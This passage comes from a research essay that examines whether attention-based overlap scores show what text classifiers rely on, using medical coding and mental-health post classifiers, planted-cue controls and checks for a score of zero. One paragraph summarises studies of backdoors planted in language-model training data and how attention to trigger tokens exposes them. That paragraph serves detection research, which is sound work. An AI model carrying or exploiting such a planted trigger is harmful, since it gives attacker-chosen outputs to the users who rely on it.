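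Another objection, which is harder to answer, is that only 181 training documents had marked evidence, while more than 47,000 had none. That may have been enough to change the attention of one final layer but too little to change what the encoder had learned. The test set was also small. The results therefore can't show what would happen if most of the training data had marked evidence.

Edin and colleagues also found that two explanations can have nearly the same overlap with the coders' marks but differ in faithfulness. Attention had an F1 of 42.2% in the model trained on marked evidence, and AttInGrad had 41.9% in the model that had learned to predict from few tokens without using any marks. But when only the highlighted tokens remained in the text, the model's probability dropped about twice as much for the attention highlights, because they had missed more of what the model needed. The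 factor of two is only a rough guide, since the two explanations come from different models, and the researchers warn against comparing models on a closely related measure of faithfulness.

By contrast, attention did become more faithful in Zhong and colleagues' sentiment classifier. Training on rationales can therefore make attention a better guide to what a model uses, but the higher overlap score isn't evidence that attention has improved in this way.

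### Performance on unfamiliar texts

A model that no longer relies on a shortcut, such as a hospital's name, should do better on texts where the shortcut doesn't work. Tests on unfamiliar texts can therefore detect a change in what the model relies on.

*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* trained the last layer's attention on human rationales in four small transformers with 110 to 160 million parameters. One task was to decide whether a sentence contains an argument about a topic such as the minimum wage. Training BERT's attention raised its F1 by 1% on test sentences about the same topics as the training sentences, and by 14% on sentences about new topics. One would expect this difference if the rationales had taught BERT to rely less on topic-specific words and more on the wording of arguments.

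But only BERT benefited in this way. ModernBERT, a newer encoder, showed no consistent gain on this task, and the two decoders didn't benefit. Over all the tasks in the study, which also included hate speech and film reviews, average F1 improved in 27 of 56 combinations of model and task, about what one would expect if the training had no effect on average. The improvement was consistent across runs in only 10 of those combinations, five of them with BERT. Each combination had only three runs, so these counts are uncertain.

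Earlier results on unfamiliar texts are also mixed. According to *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Stacey and others reported in 2022 that rationales improved natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither), both on the dataset used for training and on others. That year, Attanasio and others found that attention regularization reduced unintended gender bias in hate speech detection and helped on new datasets. But in 2025, Ferreira and others found that guiding a model with rationales doesn't necessarily improve its results on a different kind of text.

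When training on rationales helps, the words annotators marked may not be the only cause, because any extra term in the loss can reduce overfitting. Training another copy with randomly chosen words in place of the annotators' rationales would help separate the two effects. If that copy did equally well on new topics, the gain wouldn't be evidence that the model had learned from the annotators' reasons.

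The number of marked words used in training also seems to matter. For hate speech, *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* compared training on every word that any annotator marked with training on only the words that all of them marked. The larger set mostly gave better results, even though it included words the annotators disagreed about. This is another reason to prefer complete evidence to sufficient evidence for training, though the study didn't test medical texts.

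*Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* trained medical coding models on evidence chosen by a language model. The models' rationales became more similar to those of human annotators, but the study found a trade-off between this similarity and performance in assigning codes. The models could have lost useful information that the annotators had not marked. They could also have lost a shortcut that works on records from the same hospital, in which case they would be less accurate on those records but more accurate on records from other hospitals.

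Only a test on records from another place could distinguish these explanations, and the medical studies described here don't include one. Edin and colleagues used records from a single hospital. Metzner and colleagues had reports from three states, but mixed them in both the training and the test data. They could train one model on New Jersey reports without rationales and another on the same reports with rationales, then test both models in New Jersey and Utah. If adding rationales improved performance more in Utah than in New Jersey, it would be reasonable to think that the experts' marks had changed what the model relied on.

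## What a score of zero can and cannot show

Training can raise an overlap score without changing which words a model relies on. The reverse can also happen, when a model relies on the words an expert marked and still scores zero. Mohammadi and colleagues took low scores as a sign that their models might be right for the wrong reasons. They don't set out the steps between the score and that conclusion, but the argument needs at least four premises:

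1. The score measures what it claims to, which is how far the high-attention tokens coincide with the expert's marks.
2. The tokens with the highest attention are the ones the model relied on.
3. The expert's marks cover the good evidence in the text.
4. A model that relies on other words relies on a shortcut.

If each of the four premises independently had an 80% chance of being true, there would be about a 41% chance that all four were true. If one is false, the model may still use a shortcut, but a score of zero doesn't establish that it does.

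The phrase "right for the wrong reasons" also applies only to correct predictions. LLaMA labeled 73% of the posts correctly and MedAlpaca 68%, so the phrase can't describe roughly three in ten of each model's predictions.

### The score measures what it claims to

The method used to read a model's attention can by itself produce a near-zero score. When Edin and colleagues applied attention rollout to their coding models, the top five tokens included only 0.7% of the tokens that coders had marked, compared with 40.3% when they used attention from the final layer of the same models.

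Gradients have the same problem. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, trained BERT on film-review sentences in which a planted token determined the label, then checked whether that token received the highest score. It did in 99% of texts when they scored each token by the length of its gradient vector, but in only 41% to 43% when they averaged the vector's entries instead.

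Mohammadi and colleagues presumably used the same rule to calculate AO scores for all their models. Several of the smaller models scored well above zero, so the rule can't be worthless, and comparisons between similar encoders may be sound. This argument is weaker for LLaMA and MedAlpaca because they are decoders, and a rule that works for encoders may mostly measure token position in decoders.

### The tokens with the highest attention are the ones the model relied on

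A full stop can receive high attention because it holds information from the word "rent", or because it is an attention sink that adds almost nothing to the output. The model did not rely on the full stop itself in either case.

XLNet, one of the smaller WellDunn models, had an AO score of 0.03 with cross-entropy and 0.23 with gambler's loss. Its classification hardly changed, with correlations of 0.78 and 0.80. These scores don't show whether the new loss made XLNet rely on different words in a fifth of the posts or only moved its attention.

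A model can also rely on the absence of words. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with images that have a watermark at the top for one label and at the bottom for the other. A model can choose the second label because the top edge is empty. Similarly, a classifier might label a post "spiritual and emotional" because it mentions no work, illness or other people. No token in the post is then the reason for the label, so any highlight is misleading.

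Attention predicts reliance in some heads of some models. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used attention to predict the effects of deletions after learning how much weight to give each head. The premise that attention reflects reliance may therefore hold for a particular model and rule, but researchers have to test it for the model they are studying.

### The expert's marks cover the good evidence

WellXplain's annotators marked the words that expressed a post's main concern, and coders who mark sufficient evidence stop once they have enough. Some unmarked words are therefore also good evidence. Beckh and colleagues examined highlights that shared no tokens with a coder's marks and found that about half had the same meaning as the marks.

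Incomplete expert marks alone would rarely produce a score of zero over hundreds of posts. Suppose a post contains eight words that are good evidence, the expert marked four of them, and the model's top four tokens are a random choice from the eight. At least two of those four tokens would be marked 76% of the time. If the AO rule requires two marked tokens out of four, missing half the evidence would therefore lower the score to about 0.76, still far above any score in WellDunn. To score zero, the model would have to rank the unmarked evidence above the marked evidence in almost every post.

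### Relying on other words means relying on a shortcut

Bastings and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that a model learned from its training data and that probably won't hold if the data change slightly. Whether a rule is a shortcut therefore depends on how the model does on other data, which the expert's marks can't show. For example, a coding model that predicts shingles from "acyclovir" relies on a word that many coders wouldn't mark, but the rule may also work at other hospitals because they treat shingles with acyclovir too. Beckh and colleagues note that equally accurate models can follow different strategies.

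Conversely, a word that an annotator marked can be a shortcut for the model. Bastings and colleagues cite evidence that BERT classifiers trained on film reviews largely ignore the rest of the text when it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". An annotator could reasonably mark that rating as the reason for the label "negative". The overlap would then be perfect, even though the model had hardly used the rest of the review.

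Highlighted words that no expert would accept as an explanation are still a good place to start looking for a shortcut. Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, trained a model to predict from discharge summaries whether patients with kidney stones had stayed in hospital longer than the median. They used LIME rather than attention to explain the predictions, and the top tokens included underscores, numbers, "and" and "Your". A model that depends on underscores would probably fail at a hospital that formats records differently.

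However, the same study found that many highlighted tokens hardly mattered. In 20 summaries, deleting LIME's top one or two tokens usually lowered the model's confidence sharply, but further deletions after the third or fourth made little difference. An odd highlight is therefore a reason to test the model, but the token may turn out to have had no influence.

### At chance, below chance, and forced to zero

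Before looking for the cause of a low score, a researcher should compare it with chance and with the ceiling. Running the same scoring program on random tokens instead of the model's highlights gives the chance level, and running it on the expert's own marked words gives the ceiling. The next table shows three possible outcomes. The chance level of 0.15 is the estimate for an average WellXplain post, and the other figures are invented.

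| Result | Random tokens | Expert's own words | Model's tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| At chance | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Below chance | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Forced to zero | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A score at chance suggests that the attention ranking is unrelated to the expert's marks. Attention may be almost even, so tiny differences determine the top four, or information may have moved between tokens in no consistent way. The model may also rely on words unrelated to those the expert marked.

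A score below chance suggests that something regularly draws attention away from the marked words. It could be markers, punctuation, the opening words of each post, or a shortcut that always lies outside the marked words, such as a hospital's name in the heading. Such a score is stronger evidence of a systematic cause than a score at chance, but it doesn't identify the cause.

We learn nothing about the model from a score that the rule forces to zero. If we score the expert's marked words against themselves and still get zero, then the program isn't matching tokens to words, the software has cut the marked words from the input, or the rule requires more matches than the rationale has tokens.

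The zeros for LLaMA and MedAlpaca are too low to be at chance, so the scores are either below chance or forced to be zero. The published results don't include dummy runs, which could be used to distinguish between these two explanations.

Some scores of zero are partly forced. If special tokens always take three of the four places, the model can't pass. Both dummy runs still look normal, so the score counts as below chance.

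### Planting a known cue

A laboratory that gets a negative result usually runs a positive control, a sample in which the test should find something. For an overlap score, the control is a text with a planted cue that the model is known to use. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of methods that score input features, such planted shortcuts provide a controlled ground truth for what a model relies on, which human rationales alone can't.

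Bastings and colleagues developed a procedure for establishing which tokens a model uses. They enlarged each dataset by 20% with texts containing new tokens that determined the label. They trained one model on this mixture and another on the original data, then tested both on texts that all contained the new tokens. The first model was at least 99.7% accurate and the second was 50% accurate, so the first must have used the new tokens, and nothing else in those texts could have given the answer.

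Zhou and colleagues tested attention in a recurrent network with a single attention layer. They gave 12,000 beer reviews random labels, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative, so that only the articles could reveal the label. The network was more than 97% accurate, but the articles received 8.6% of its attention, only slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words.

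In two further versions, only the articles in one half of each review revealed the label. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on each version 11 times, and its accuracy was always above 97%.

| Words that reveal the label | Share of words | Average share of attention | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All articles | 7.9% | 10.3% | 2.4 points |
| Articles in the first half | 4.1% | 15.9% | 25.7 points |
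| Articles in the second half | 3.8% | 12.0% | 8.4 points |

In one run of the second version, nearly all the attention was on the informative articles, but this didn't happen in other runs. In the third version, the useless articles in the first half received about as much attention as the ones that revealed the label. If an expert had marked the informative articles, most of these networks would have had poor overlap scores even though they relied on exactly the marked words.

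Models could find the cue. Zhou and colleagues also trained models that first select some words and then classify the review from those words alone. When all articles revealed the label, nearly all of these models selected articles almost perfectly.

These results apply to recurrent networks, and later work on transformers is more favorable to attention. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted actors' names in film reviews and trained GPT-2, a decoder, to classify the reviews. One name appeared only in positive training reviews and another only in negative ones. The names were in 0.3% of the training set. To confirm that the model used them, the researchers swapped names in the test reviews. Accuracy on positive reviews was 84% with the original actor and 54% with the actor from the negative reviews.

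A few heads in the last layers produced much of the effect. The most important one gave more attention to the planted name than to random names. Eshuijs and colleagues used such heads to score each token:

score = Σ a(h) × v(h)

A token's score is a sum over the heads that strongly affect the label. For each head h, a(h) is the attention weight that the final position gives to the token, and v(h) is how far the information at that token would push the output toward one label or the other. An attention sink with a large weight but almost no information scores close to zero. The method distinguished planted names from random ones about as well as LIME did, and it needed one pass through the model instead of 3,000. Misleading names lowered accuracy by an average of 30 points, but by 6 when the heads were switched off.

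The method can mislead even when a model reads the whole text properly. Eshuijs and colleagues warn that the information may then collect at a final token, such as a full stop, which would get a high score.

Raw attention alone can reveal a very strong cue. *AtPatch* (2026) studied backdoors, cues that an attacker plants in the training data so that a model gives a chosen output whenever they appear. The average attention weight on the backdoor tokens was 0.71. Setting the attention to those tokens to zero left 3 successful attacks, while doing the same to other tokens left an average of 99.3. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) also reports very high attention to such tokens, but its figures are for heads whose attention shifts to the planted token, so they don't establish that an average over all heads would reveal it.

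Whether attention points to a planted cue depends on the model, the heads and the strength of the cue. Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" of the chosen method on a model that is guaranteed to use a known feature, before applying the method to the real model.

For the AO score, a researcher could add the phrase "green kettle" to some training posts and label them all "physical". The phrase needs two words because a single token can't make up half of the top four. If adding the phrase to test posts changes the predicted label to "physical", and deleting it changes the label back, the model relies on it. The researcher then computes the AO score with "green kettle" as the rationale. If that score is also near zero, the zero for the real rationales can't show that the model didn't use them.

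A high score in the control would be encouraging but not decisive, because a planted phrase is simpler than real evidence and the model trained on it isn't the model being studied. In one recurrent network that Bastings and colleagues tested, a gradient method always ranked a single planted token first, but its precision fell to 0.35 on long film reviews when the label depended on two tokens together.

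### Rival explanations and how to check them

The table lists nine explanations for a zero and one check for each. The first two checks don't require any new output from the model.

| Explanation | Check | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated input | Score only posts that fit within the input limit | The score rises |
| Misaligned tokens | On those same posts, run the expert's own words through the scoring program | They also score near zero |
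| Special tokens | Remove markers and punctuation before choosing the top four | The score rises |
| Position effect | Put the same neutral sentence before every post | The highest attention moves to that sentence |
| Wrong heads | Pick the best single head on half the posts and score it on the rest | It scores well above chance |
| Paraphrase | Ask a clinician whether the highlights mean the same as the marks | Many do |
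| Incomplete marking | Ask a second expert to mark every word that supports the label | The score rises with the new marks |
| Information moved to other tokens | Delete the marked words and keep the high-attention tokens | The prediction changes |
| A real shortcut | Swap the suspected cue for a neutral equivalent | The prediction changes, though the expert's reasons are intact |

More than one explanation can be true, so a researcher should keep checking after the first positive result. A check that removes all common words along with the punctuation would also delete "no", a word that can reverse a medical finding. The deletion check has to remove all the marked words together, because if either of two marked words is enough for the label, deleting only one has no effect.

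A model can also make confident predictions from text that deletion has garbled. Miok and colleagues randomly removed words from an invented medical note 500 times, and in 86 cases the model still gave "long stay" a probability above 0.75. One of those versions began "Patient a 65-year-old with type diabetes". Deleting the same number of random words provides a comparison. Swapping words instead of deleting them, as Eshuijs and colleagues did with names, leaves a normal sentence.

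### RoBERTa's score of 0.00

RoBERTa trained with cross-entropy is a good case for these checks because it classified well and other evidence exists about the same posts.

**Truncated input.** This is unlikely to be the cause, because most posts fit within the input limit.

Misaligned tokens are a serious possible explanation for the scores at or near zero. RoBERTa, XLNet, LLaMA and MedAlpaca use tokenizers that attach a special character to words after a space, and the other five models don't. Excluding runs with gambler's loss, those four models have the lowest AO scores, between 0 and 0.03, while the others score between 0.10 and 0.26. A program that compared tokens with words letter by letter would produce this pattern. XLNet's 0.23 with gambler's loss is strong evidence against such an error, unless the two runs used different code. The models also differ in other ways that could explain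 the pattern. Running the expert's own words through the program would settle the question in minutes.

**Special tokens.** These are another strong suspect, because RoBERTa's two markers and a full stop could fill three of the four places.

RoBERTa is an encoder without a causal mask, so averaging its attention doesn't automatically favor early tokens. Checking for this bias matters more for LLaMA and MedAlpaca, which use causal masks.

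A score of zero could come from measuring the wrong attention heads. Mohammadi and colleagues don't report which heads they used, so this remains possible. Anyone with the trained model could check this by scoring each head separately.

Paraphrase and incomplete marking may both lower the score, but neither is likely to reduce it to zero. Short posts contain few alternative phrases for the same problem, and if a model attended to good evidence, that evidence would often include marked words.

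It is plausible that information moved to other tokens, because Garg's LIME test showed that a separately trained RoBERTa was sensitive to most of the marked words. But Mohammadi and colleagues write that results from LIME and similar methods agree with their own findings, and that claim is hard to reconcile with Garg's result.

The LIME test suggests that RoBERTa uses the marked words, but it doesn't rule out a shortcut. LIME also selected many unmarked words, and some of them could be cues that work only in these two forums. To check for this, a researcher could replace the most frequent unmarked words LIME selected with neutral ones and test the model on posts from elsewhere.

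On this evidence, special tokens and a matching error are more plausible explanations for the score of 0.00 than a shortcut, and both are easy to check. Until someone checks them, the score is not a good reason to believe that RoBERTa classified the posts for the wrong reasons.

### What the zero does establish

If the program matched tokens to words correctly, the zeros in WellDunn support the narrower conclusion that, in almost every post, a screening tool that used the same rule to highlight the four tokens with the highest attention would not show a clinician the expert's reasons for the label.
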